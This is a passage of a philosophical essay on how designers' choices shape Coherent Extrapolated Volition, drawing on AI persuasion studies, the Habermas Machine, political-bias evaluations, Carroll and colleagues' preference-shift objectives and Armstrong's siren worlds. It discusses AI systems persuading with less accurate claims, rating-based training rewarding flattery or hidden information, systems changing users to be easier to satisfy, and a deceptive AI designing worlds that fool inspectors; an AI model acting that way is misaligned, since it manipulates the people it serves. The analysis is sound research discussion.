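The obvious candidates are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A developer first trains the model on an enormous collection of writing. The model is then more likely to write about subjects that many authors have covered than subjects few have, and to use those authors' terms. If most of the pages on farming come from countries with supermarkets, Fred will probably hear more about food prices than about hunting grounds.

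The developer then trains the text predictor to answer questions by giving it sample conversations to imitate and, often, by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. If the raters like confident answers, the model will tend to leave out qualifications, even though nobody decided to withhold them from Fred.

Developers also write instructions for the model, and even these are hard to make neutral. "Give Fred full information about farming" leaves open which facts matter, as it did in the full-information accounts. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even asking people what they value takes a prior judgement. Finding out whether a person cares about integrity requires asking about particular conflicts, such as truth-telling against kindness, and only someone who already has the concept of integrity would know to ask about those. When the instructions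 don't supply such judgements, the model relies on its training.

Training can have a large effect even when nobody outside the company knows what changed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. The two were probably the same size and differed in their later training, which OpenAI had not described. When the researchers told both to argue for a political position, the newer version moved people's opinions 3.5 points further on a 100-point scale, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

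Anyone who suspects a leaflet of bias can ask the people who wrote it why they left something out. A developer may be unable to explain why its model mentions food prices first, because that order results from thousands of earlier decisions that people made for other reasons. With an AI teacher, the designers therefore don't choose the individual lessons, but they still influence the result. In the notation used earlier, they pick the teacher, which picks the curriculum e, and a different teacher might have led Fred to a different V(p, e).

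### Persuasion by volume

The GPT-4o comparison comes from a much larger project, which shows how much AI models can change people's views when used to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that heard no persuasion.

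A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Using personal information to tailor arguments to each participant, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, added less than half a point. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points.

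Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

This reduced accuracy. Raters judged 81% of all the claims accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. The researchers also trained some models to persuade. At each turn, the system wrote at least a dozen possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations improved accuracy by almost five points,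 with no clear gain in persuasion. So a developer's choice of training target can affect how much of what Fred hears is true, even if the target doesn't include truth.

However, the false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They think inaccuracy may be a by-product of saying so much. This is good news for anyone who wants an honest teacher, but it also means a ban on falsehood might leave most of a teacher's influence intact.

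Human teachers have influence too, and a defender of AI might say that an AI teacher only does the same thing faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran 18,978 written conversations in which AI systems competed with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

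The AI outperformed even debaters coached against it, but did no better than them when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. The limits reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The rate of claims seems to explain most of the AI's advantage, although slowing a system down also changes other things about a conversation.

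Listeners were poor at detecting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling well taught as accurate ones were. Participants in a deliberative poll can at least notice a pushy moderator, but the designers could learn very little about Fred's teacher from his sense of having learned a lot.

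These systems had instructions to persuade, which a teacher would not have. The figures therefore show how far a designer could steer people on purpose, and an honest designer's accidental influence may be much smaller. The effects also faded over five to ten months, the AI's from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' to an undetectable level.

Fading offers less protection in an extrapolation than in life. The participants went home to newspapers, relatives and other arguments, which probably undid much of the AI's influence. An extrapolated Fred meets only the influences that the procedure includes, and the same AI could keep teaching him for fifty years. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the companies that supply persuasive systems could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. CEV would give its designers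 a similar advantage if it used a single teacher for all of humanity.

### A mediator that supplies no facts

An AI could instead help people find agreement without teaching them about the issue. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind and called the Habermas Machine after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. It works with groups of about five people who never talk to one another directly.

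1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick which ones to show.
4. The participants rank those statements and criticise the winner.
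5. The system drafts new statements in the light of the criticisms, and the participants rank these too.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Groups also ended less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change.

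The direction in which people's views moved matters for programmer bias. The researchers recruited a sample of 200 people that resembled the British population and had every group discuss the same nine questions. They found some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of the questions. For example, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%.

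People who consider one another's reasons may tend to reach these views, or the models may have favoured them. To check, Tessler and colleagues measured whether the machine's statements leaned further towards one side than the group's opinions did. Seeing more statements that leaned towards a position was positively associated with a group moving towards it, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

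The test provides useful evidence against a crude slant, but it compares statements only on a scale from agreement to disagreement. A mediator that always discussed prisons in terms of rehabilitation and never in terms of victims could stay in the middle of that scale and still influence people's final views. All the groups also used the same system, so a more direct test would give comparable groups mediators trained by different developers.

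The machine's builders recognise that they had to make choices of this sort. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), their later paper, describes fairness as depending on three parts of the system. The drafts may not cover the group's range of views. The predictions may be worse for people who don't write standard English, which in effect miscounts their votes. And the voting rule can treat everyone equally or give extra weight to the person who objects most. In the original experiments, minority members made up 29% of the divided groups on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statement, but 36% in the revised one. More data about the participants won't settle whether 36% is too much, because that depends on what a fair compromise is.

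*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites two critics who go further. Volpe argues that aiming at consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, and Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the targets and the voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. On this account, a machine that supplies no facts can still teach people to look for a statement that everyone can accept.

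It also can't educate anybody. Tessler and colleagues say it doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. In a later paper, they consider adding an AI expert to answer participants' questions, but warn that selecting the most relevant facts could become "cooking the books". Fred knows nothing about AI, so most of his information would have to come from the expert.

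Newer systems move closer to CEV. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so that people don't have to keep reading and writing as a discussion develops. But each person's contribution then depends on how well a model predicts how that person would respond to things they have not yet heard. Fred's representative would have to guess his response to ideas that no one in his band has ever discussed.

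### How developers measure even-handedness

Developers have started to test their models for political bias, and such a test would be a natural way to choose Fred's teacher. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to emotionally charged, from the left and from the right. Another model graded the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as its own, dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, covering legitimate viewpoints unequally, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of bias. Bias appeared mainly in answers to charged questions, which suggests that what Fred learns could depend on his mood when he asks.

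Anthropic published a different test a month later in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It used 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, and a grader checked whether the model had helped both equally well. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94% of the time, but it acknowledged opposing arguments in only 28% of its answers. A model can score high on the first measure and low on the second by writing equally one-sided essays for both sides, and Fred would read only the essay he had asked for.

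Each of these measures relies on its own definition of balance, as does Tessler and colleagues' check of the Habermas Machine.

| Measure | What counts as balanced | How a slanted teacher could pass |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five faults | The model adds no political opinion and covers the legitimate viewpoints fairly | It leaves out a viewpoint that its developer doesn't regard as legitimate |
| Anthropic's paired requests | The model helps both sides equally well | Both answers share an assumption that neither side questions |
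| Anthropic's count of opposing arguments | The answer acknowledges the other side | It mentions only the other side's weaker arguments |
| Weights in the Habermas Machine | Each opinion influences the statement in proportion to its supporters | It reports fairly on opinions that are all ill informed |

All the tests can expose a model that flatters one party. But they have the same problem as balanced briefing booklets when it isn't settled what the sides are, or when the evidence strongly favors one of them. A model that writes equally convincing essays for a strong case and a weak one will do well on the paired test but leave Fred misinformed.

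Language models usually do the grading as well. If the grader and the teacher learned from similar text, the grader may fail to flag what the teacher leaves out. Using a grader from another company helps a little, though companies train their models on much of the same internet text.

### Serving wishes that the teaching changes

The designers could train the teacher to serve Fred's wishes instead of trying to define a balanced lesson. But the teaching changes those wishes, so the designers would have to say which ones count. Carroll and colleagues, whose example of Bob the conspiracy theorist appeared earlier, formally modeled this problem.

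Standard models of a decision-making AI contain the states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the world, and a reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ, which include everything that affects how a person evaluates what happens. An action can now change both the world and θ, and the reward for the same event can depend on θ. If one plan is best according to every θ the person could reach, the AI can safely follow it. If no such plan exists, the model is "normatively ambiguous" and somebody has to choose an objective, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

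| Objective | Whose wishes count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, the wishes the person has then | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The wishes she ends up with | Permits any influence that she approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | The wishes she starts with | Can lock those wishes in, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The wishes she would have developed without the AI | Can't improve on that development, and can still reward influence |
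| Constrained real-time reward | Her wishes at each moment, as long as they develop as they would have without the AI | May permit almost no action |
| Myopic reward | Her present wishes, looking only one step ahead | Can still reward influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of wishes that somebody has identified as correct | Somebody has to identify it, and acting on it can still change her |
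| ParetoUD | Every set of wishes she could have, none of which may do worse than if the AI had done nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how the initial-reward objective, which sounds safest, fails. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves his initial wishes will encourage him to become one. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted that.

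Final reward is the most relevant objective for an AI teacher, because Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles it. People compare answers after reading them, so a model can earn a high rating by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If Fred rated his lessons after taking them, the training would reward lessons that change him into someone who is satisfied with them, even though the designers could say that he had trained his own teacher.

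A long course makes some of these problems worse. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system that maximises real-time reward will change a person if the changed person is easier to satisfy in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead. Suppose changing Fred lowers his satisfaction by 1,000 points at the start and then adds one point a week. An AI that plans ten years ahead leaves him alone because the weekly gains total only 520 points, but one that plans fifty years ahead changes him because they total 2,600.

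ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, avoids this by requiring that no version of the person would have preferred the AI to do nothing. This would protect Bob, because his original self wants no conspiracy material. But the reluctant pupil in the literacy course has the same numbers as Bob, so ParetoUD would also forbid teaching him to read. Any objective based only on those numbers has to permit both or forbid both.

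Carroll and colleagues place CEV under privileged reward, since it judges everything by one set of wishes, those of the extrapolated person. As earlier sections showed, those wishes depend on the curriculum somebody chooses. CEV could also change the people it serves. Even if the designers found exactly the right wishes, an AI acting on them could turn the actual Fred into someone with quite different wishes, much as Derek's ambition turned him into a man who hates poetry.

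CEV only predicts an education, so no teacher can make the real Fred easier to please while the AI is reading his values. But if the AI selects the predicted teacher because its pupils end up satisfied, that teacher can still be one that makes the predicted Fred easier to please.

### Searching for what people will approve

A search can go wrong in the same way without a teacher. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 post, Stuart Armstrong imagines an evil AI whose only power is to show people possible future worlds. It must present each world honestly, and people decide whether to create it. The AI designs a "siren world", which seems better the longer people look at it but contains suffering somewhere too complicated for them to find. The world confirms viewers' ideas about a good life, then develops ideas they only half held, so they feel that they are learning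 what they truly value.

Armstrong then considers a case without an AI. If siren worlds are possible, an exhaustive search through all possible worlds will find them, and they will score highly on whatever checks people use. He thinks genuinely good worlds may outnumber them, since hiding misery takes extra machinery. But the highest scores may go to "marketing worlds", which needn't hide anything terrible but impress inspectors more than they should. Adding more checks doesn't solve this, because the search then favours worlds that pass those checks too.

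The danger depends on how hard one searches. Suppose one candidate curriculum in a million wins approval by seducing the learner, and that seduction always beats honest merit. (The figures are invented.) If the designers try 1,000 curricula at random and keep the one its graduates like best, the chance that they pick a seductive one is about 0.1%. If they try ten million, it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995.

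The larger search looks more thorough, but it almost guarantees the wrong result.

Armstrong's remedy is to search less. People could accept a world that seems good enough instead of seeking the best, or consider only the futures that a few real decisions could produce. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices give about 33.6 million possible futures, and he expects few of them, if any, to be marketing worlds. By that standard, current systems search very little, for example when they pick the most persuasive of a dozen replies.

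He adds the condition that none of the options may come from something that optimises for approval. An AI teacher that learned from its pupils' ratings would fail that condition. Even if the designers picked the first acceptable course it offered, every course would already be the product of a long search for what pupils like.

One commenter on the post says this danger is why he never considered an alternative to CEV that asks what people would think of a world after viewing it through some fixed window. CEV has an advantage here because it starts from people and works forwards, instead of starting from finished worlds and asking people to approve them. It loses that advantage if anyone selects the curriculum by how much the people it teaches approve. Similarly, the endorsement standard works as a check on a curriculum chosen for other reasons, but becomes dangerous if the curriculum is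 chosen to meet it.

### Manipulating someone with the truth

Perhaps the designers could permit any teaching that informs Fred and forbid any that manipulates him. People often suggest three tests for telling the two apart: whether the teacher is truthful, whether it is open about its methods, and whether the learner would object after finding out what it did.

Suppose an AI teacher has a library of 400 true facts about animals and farming, half of which favour the farming proposal. If it uses 37 facts in each conversation, it can hold five conversations using only facts that favour the proposal, without repeating any.

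A true but misleading statement passes the test of truthfulness. A rule against misleading statements would be stricter, but it is hard to apply. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which persuaders tried to talk people into a wrong answer. The AI made misleading but true statements in 37% of its conversations and false ones in 51%. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other label, with an agreement score of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Persuaders misled people without also lying in only 1.4% of conversations, but they were free to lie. A system that couldn't lie would have more reason to look for truths that mislead.

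Openness helps more, because if the teacher tells Fred that it chose only facts in favour of the proposal, he can ask for the others. But knowing about a method doesn't always defeat it. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knew exactly how the prosecutor had designed his investigation, and the design still worked. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive. Openness is also limited when the teacher is a language model, because its developer can publish the instructions and describe the training, but that may not explain why the model chose these facts for Fred.

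The third test looks strongest because it lets the learner judge. Edelman and colleagues similarly distinguish value changes that a person would endorse after further reflection from those that come from pressure or manipulation. But the learner's answer depends on when he is asked, as it did with Bob. Before the first conversation, Fred might object even to a good education, and after five he may thank the teacher for not wasting his time on the other side.

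The designers could give him the 200 facts that the teacher left out and then ask whether he objects to the course. If he did, that would be good evidence that the teacher had manipulated him. He would still have heard the favourable facts first, so the designers might also run the course in the opposite order and see whether he objects to that.

This would catch a teacher that withholds facts, but not one that never had them. Suppose the training data contains a great deal about cattle and almost nothing about what fish feel. The teacher can then tell Fred everything it has learned and explain exactly how it chose each lesson. Fred will have nothing to object to, because neither he nor the teacher will detect the gap.

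## Letting people decide how they are taught

The main defence of CEV against programmer bias is that the designers' curriculum need not be final, because the procedure extrapolates wishes "as we wish that extrapolated" and can replace itself. If Fred would rather learn about farming from a calf than from an economist, the procedure should detect this and teach him that way. People would then correct any slant in the first curriculum themselves.

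On this view, the designers need only an initial dynamic good enough to work out what people would want to replace it with. Yudkowsky compares this to building an AI just clever enough to improve its own code. But he also says that one "cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". Engineers must be able to build the first version, and it must already be able to answer very hard questions.

### Which question comes first

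Yudkowsky has the procedure determine whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it determines what kind of AI Fred wants. If Fred disowns his hatred of Steve at the first step, it doesn't affect the second. If the order were reversed, the hatred could influence the design of the AI that later decides whether hatred counts.

The designers still have to decide whether the present Fred or an educated Fred answers the first question. The present Fred may be ashamed of his doubts about the river spirit and ask that the procedure leave them out. An educated Fred might want them included, but somebody would have to educate him before he could answer.

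A similar circle appears when a reader suggests that a rare group's vision might be a better goal, perhaps one that most people would share once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky answers that asking how a person would define "flongy", a made-up word, if he were flongier means nothing until someone has defined the word. But the procedure can ask how a person would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster. It can then make him wiser by that definition, ask him for a better one, and repeat this until his answers stop changing.

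Someone still has to define "knew more" and "thought faster" for the first round. How much those definitions matter depends on the result of repeating the process.

### A first choice that disappears

Let s be the share of lessons that rely on argument, while the rest rely on first-hand experience. After each round, the learners choose the mix for the next one. (The figures here are invented.) For each new lesson, the procedure picks a learner at random and asks which method to use. Half the learners answer from habit, so they pick argument with probability s. The other half have a preference of their own and pick argument 60% of the time, whatever their schooling. The next share is therefore

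0.5 × s + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 + 0.5s.

If the designers begin with no argument, the share of argument rises to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525. If they begin with only argument, it falls to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65. Both sequences approach 0.6, the only share that the rule leaves unchanged, and after ten rounds they are about 0.001 apart. By then the designers' first choice has almost no effect, as Yudkowsky would hope, and the 0.6 comes from the learners.

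### A first choice that decides everything

Now suppose that all the learners answer from habit, and that a panel of three decides each lesson by majority vote. The probability that at least two of the three pick argument is

3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 3s² − 2s³.

| Round | 0.3 + 0.5s, from 0 | 0.3 + 0.5s, from 1 | 3s² − 2s³, from 0.45 | 3s² − 2s³, from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
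| 2 | 0.450 | 0.700 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 6 | 0.591 | 0.606 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 8 | 0.598 | 0.602 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The panels magnify any small majority. If the designers start at 0.45, the course ends up with almost no argument in it, and if they start at 0.55, it ends up as almost all argument. Every round follows the learners' choices, and in both cases the learners end up unanimously endorsing their own curriculum. A visitor who saw only one result would find a population that wanted no change, and would have no reason to suspect that a slightly different start had produced the opposite.

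Yudkowsky allows for several self-consistent ends. He suggests that a CEV could survey the possible starts and ends, using the opinions humane philosophers would have of them, to see whether one stands out as best. But philosophers who had learned everything through argument might well prefer the end with the most argument in it, so somebody has to decide how to educate the philosophers.

### The condition for forgetting the start

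What separates the two examples is whether repetition shrinks differences or enlarges them. Let F(e) be the curriculum that the learners choose after taking curriculum e, and let d measure how different two curricula are. F is a contraction if there is some number k below 1 such that, for all e and e′,

d(F(e), F(e′)) ≤ k × d(e, e′).

Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that, under some technical conditions on the space of possibilities, a contraction has exactly one resting point and reaches it from every start. Other rules can also end up at the same place from every start, but contraction is the standard way to guarantee it. The rule 0.3 + 0.5s is a contraction with k = 0.5. The panel rule is not a contraction, because near s = 0.5 it multiplies gaps by about 1.5 each round.

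A contraction here means that learners with very different educations want the next curricula to be more alike than their own were. That seems plausible for arithmetic but much less so for religion, since the graduates of two strict religious schools may each want the next generation to attend their own school.

How quickly the difference shrinks also matters. With k at 0.95, up to 60% of the original difference remains after ten rounds, and reducing it to a thousandth could take 135. Yudkowsky would track how far each round has taken people from their present selves, and he trusts positive instructions less as that distance grows. The rounds that reduce the designers' influence also take Fred further from his present self, so a procedure that stopped at medium distance might leave much of that influence in place.

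People could also end the process early by making their choice permanent. Yudkowsky tries to keep irreversible steps out of the initial dynamic. He worries about including a rule that requires compromise, because people would then have to compromise over how to abolish it. Yet he guesses that the first successor will have a bill of rights, which might bind every later version. If the learners in the first example made their curriculum permanent after one round, they would fix the share of argument at 0.3 or 0.8, depending on where the designers started.

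Even if the process is a contraction, the designers still have to choose the rule. In the first example, half the learners have a preference of their own, and single learners decide the lessons. If panels of three decide instead, every starting point still leads to one resting point, but that point moves from 0.60 to about 0.76. Both voting methods look fair, and switching between them permanently changes the result. The learners could vote on which method to use, but someone would have to choose a method for that vote.

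### Decisions that come before the process

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, makes this objection in a general form. Designers have to decide at the outset whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it would need them already settled in order to make them. Democracies face an equivalent problem in deciding who gets to vote on who gets to vote. Baum notes that women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. If the men had refused, later all-male votes could have kept women excluded.

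CEV treats animals in a similar way. In his later restatement, Yudkowsky leaves them out of the initial group because extrapolated humans can add them if they decide to. Including them from the start could be an irreversible mistake, since the extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes and outvote everyone else. This precaution is sensible, but it lets humans decide whether animals count. He also thinks that "everyone alive now" is an obvious group for people to settle on. A commenter lists several rivals, including everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is obvious enough to end the argument.

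Baum points out that designers who want to measure people's idealised values must still decide whether people reflect alone or in groups, and for how long. These decisions also shape how people are taught. Yudkowsky prefers groups because he expects people to become nicer in company. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. Asking the learners to choose doesn't settle this, because designers would first have to decide whether the learners consider the question alone or in groups.

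How people are asked can matter too. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her habits would speed, while one that asked her how it should drive would save energy. Similarly, a learner might recommend teaching others by argument but choose stories for himself. The next value of s would then depend on whether the procedure followed his advice or his behaviour.

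Baum extends the objection in his later paper on manipulating a society's values. He uses "manipulation" broadly enough to include teaching ethics, which he thinks is usually good, as well as forced "re-education", which he condemns. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. He argues that they can't derive it from society's values, because the standard affects what those values turn out to be. He suggests three tests that a good manipulation might pass:

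- The existing process for making collective decisions supports it.
- It gives that process better rules about standing, measurement or aggregation, as women's suffrage did.
- An ethical theory that doesn't depend on people's combined values approves of it.

None of these frees the designers from judging the first curriculum themselves. No collective process exists yet to support that curriculum, and once one does, its voters will be people the curriculum has taught. To call a way of measuring values "better", the designers need a view about what good measurement is, and if they rely on an ethical theory, they have to pick one. The regress objection is that learners choose their curriculum by standards they owe partly to an earlier curriculum, and the chain goes back to one the designers wrote.

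### Starting somewhere

One reply is that all values have a history like this. People don't choose their parents or their first language, and they judge their upbringing with minds it helped to form. If unchosen influences made a person's values somebody else's, no one would have values of their own and there would be nothing to extrapolate.

The argument is surely right that education needs a starting point, but it is weaker on who sets that starting point. Children grow up in millions of different households, so no one family decides what humanity will care about. Parents also can't use a predictor to compare the adults that forty different upbringings would produce.

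The more persuasive reply concerns whose standards the AI should use to choose among people's values. If someone proposes that the AI extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred, Yudkowsky asks where they got the idea that compassion is better. It came from a human mind, so he would extrapolate the ability to make such judgements instead of writing this one conclusion into the code. In the later restatement, he considers the objection that the designer decides everything anyway, because she chooses how to combine what people want. He answers that this doesn't entitle her to become "God-Emperor of the Universe". An AI that gives everyone a volcano lair because its designer likes volcano lairs imposes more on people than an AI that works out what they would want.

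Baum partly agrees, since he allows that drawing on everyone's views may reduce how much designers impose their own. The regress shows that designers' influence can't be zero, but not that all designs are equally bad. But the panel example limits this reply. Its designers write no conclusions into the code and consult the learners in every round, yet the choice between 0.45 and 0.55 decides the outcome. Asking people is less overbearing than telling them, but it doesn't guarantee that designers have less influence.

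Yudkowsky also uses the example of ancient Greeks who have to program a superintelligence. If they wrote in their own values, he says, the result would be glorious deaths in battle. They would do better with a criterion abstract enough to allow moral progress they couldn't foresee. For this criterion, he suggests the three directions in his restatement: more knowledge, more arguments and more self-knowledge.

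Many people would probably accept those criteria as their own once they heard them, so the criteria are more than a designer's private tastes. But they are what one would expect from someone who thinks highly of argument. Someone who believed that raising a child or nursing a dying parent teaches more than any debate might have added lived experience to the list, and in the examples above she would start from a lower value of s.

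### A course that teaches people to approve of it

Yudkowsky relies on regret to reveal a bad start. If people would scream at what the AI was doing, the rules would change, and if they would "predictably scream later, the rules change now". This detects any teaching that people come to hate, but not teaching that leaves them grateful, as Bob was.

A school could teach Fred that wisdom begins with humility, that humble people trust their teachers, and that his doubts show how much he still has to learn. He would leave happy and recommend the same course for the next round. In the notation above, F(e) = e, so the process would have settled.

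A good course can settle in the same way, so Fred's approval is no sign that anything went wrong. But it is also weak evidence that things went right. Suppose a judge thinks a course is as likely to be good as bad. If 90% of good courses win their graduates' approval and only 30% of bad ones do, learning that the graduates approve raises his probability that the course is good from 0.5 to 0.75. If bad courses also teach their graduates to approve, and succeed 90% of the time, the same news leaves his probability at 0.5.

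The designers could also ask the graduates of each course to judge the other courses. In the panel example, this would reveal the disagreement at once, because the people at each end would reject the other end's curriculum. It wouldn't show which curriculum to prefer, and counting the votes could favor the course whose graduates are less tolerant. Suppose the school of humility and a more tolerant school each have 100 graduates. The graduates of the school of humility approve only of their own course, while those of the tolerant school approve of both. The school of humility wins by 200 approvals to 100.

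### Asking before the first lesson

Endorsement also requires people to accept the curriculum beforehand, and the school of humility might not meet that requirement. If someone told Fred plainly what the course would do to him, he would probably refuse it, as Bob would refuse the conspiracy material. Fred's refusal would carry some weight because the course would not yet have affected his judgement.

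But Fred has to know what he is agreeing to. "You will learn how other people live" and "You will stop believing in the spirit of the river" could both be true of the same course, and he might accept it under one description and refuse it under the other. A complete description would teach him most of the course, so someone has to write a short one, and in doing so they already choose some of what he is taught.

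Telling Fred how he will turn out causes a different problem. If his present self could veto that outcome, the veto would protect his prejudices along with everything else he believes. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there.

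Baum describes a case where the earlier self may have been right. The philosopher David Benatar argues, from carefully considered premises, that it is wrong to have children and that humanity should therefore die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want this before he thought about it so hard, and thinks the reflection made his values worse. The earlier self would object in both cases, so we can't use the objection alone to distinguish moral progress from a mistake.

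Fred might instead consent to a method without knowing where it leads. Yudkowsky compares CEV to a case in which two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron. They could still agree to let an AI work out the answer by sound statistical reasoning. Agreeing would be easier before either had seen the result, since neither could then choose the method based on its answer.

The comparison works less well for values that education helps to form. The electron's mass doesn't depend on which sound method scientists choose, but Fred's values may depend on how he is taught. He may also consent to several methods, like the student who would welcome either law or medical school. Suppose he would accept ten out of a hundred possible courses both before and after taking them, and six of the ten would lead him to support the farming proposal and four to oppose it. Designers can then determine his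 answer by choosing among those ten courses, even if they respect his consent.

Consent given beforehand may be more useful for ruling things out. Fred could ask the procedure to ignore any later version of himself who had stopped listening to objections. This request fits the idea of extrapolating people as they wish to be extrapolated, and it would disqualify most graduates of the school of humility, even if they were happy. But it protects him only against dangers he can foresee, and he is unlikely to foresee, for example, that his teacher has read almost nothing about fish.

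A devout neighbour could likewise ask the procedure to ignore any later version of himself who had lost his faith. If the designers honour both requests, nothing the neighbour learns can count against his religion. If they honour only Fred's, they have decided for the neighbour that an open mind matters more than faith.

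## Limiting and measuring the influence that remains

Even if people can correct their own teaching, some of the designers' influence may remain. The designers therefore also need ways to limit and measure that influence. The simplest way to measure it is to teach people from several curricula and compare the results.

### An audit with four curricula

Suppose four teams each write a complete course. An AI then predicts how people would vote after each one on two proposals: X, a worldwide ban on child labour, and Y, the farming proposal. It simulates a separate random sample of 1,000 people for each course. (All the figures are invented.)

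| Curriculum | Support for X | Standard error | Support for Y | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 1.3 | 35% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 81% | 1.2 | 62% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 76% | 1.4 | 48% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.3 | 71% | 1.4 |

The standard error shows how far a figure is likely to be off because of who happened to be sampled. For a share p among n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the first figure for X has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22/1000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

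The curricula seem to have a small effect on X. The largest gap, between curricula 2 and 3, is 5 points. Its standard error is √(1.24² + 1.35²) ≈ 1.8 points, so the gap is 2.7 times its standard error. Because the auditors picked the largest of six possible gaps, this is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the pair in advance. A chi-squared test allows for this by comparing all four figures at once. By that test, chance alone would produce differences this large about 3% of the time. Most of the smaller gaps, such as the one between 80% and 81%, could easily be chance.

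None of this affects the verdict on X, since even the lowest figure is 19 standard errors above one half. The verdict on Y depends on the curriculum. Two courses produce clear majorities for it, one produces a clear majority against it, and another's 48% is too close to half to show a majority either way. Simulating more people wouldn't remove this dependence. With a million people per course, the standard errors would fall to about 0.05 points, but the results could still range from 35% to 71%.

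An AI that pooled all 4,000 answers would overstate the evidence that a majority supports Y. It would find 54% support with a standard error of 0.8 points, but that error accounts only for which people were sampled. If the four courses are a sample of the many that somebody could have written, the relevant sample size is four. The four results have a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 15.8/√4 = 7.9 points, and 54% is hardly any evidence of a majority.

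Similar totals can also hide changes in individuals' answers. If the same 1,000 people took curricula 2 and 3, totals of 81% and 76% would mean that anywhere from 50 to 430 of them answered differently. An AI can check this by giving every simulated person each of the four curricula afresh. Experimenters can't do this with real people, who remember the first curriculum when they take the second.

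### Acting only where the curricula agree

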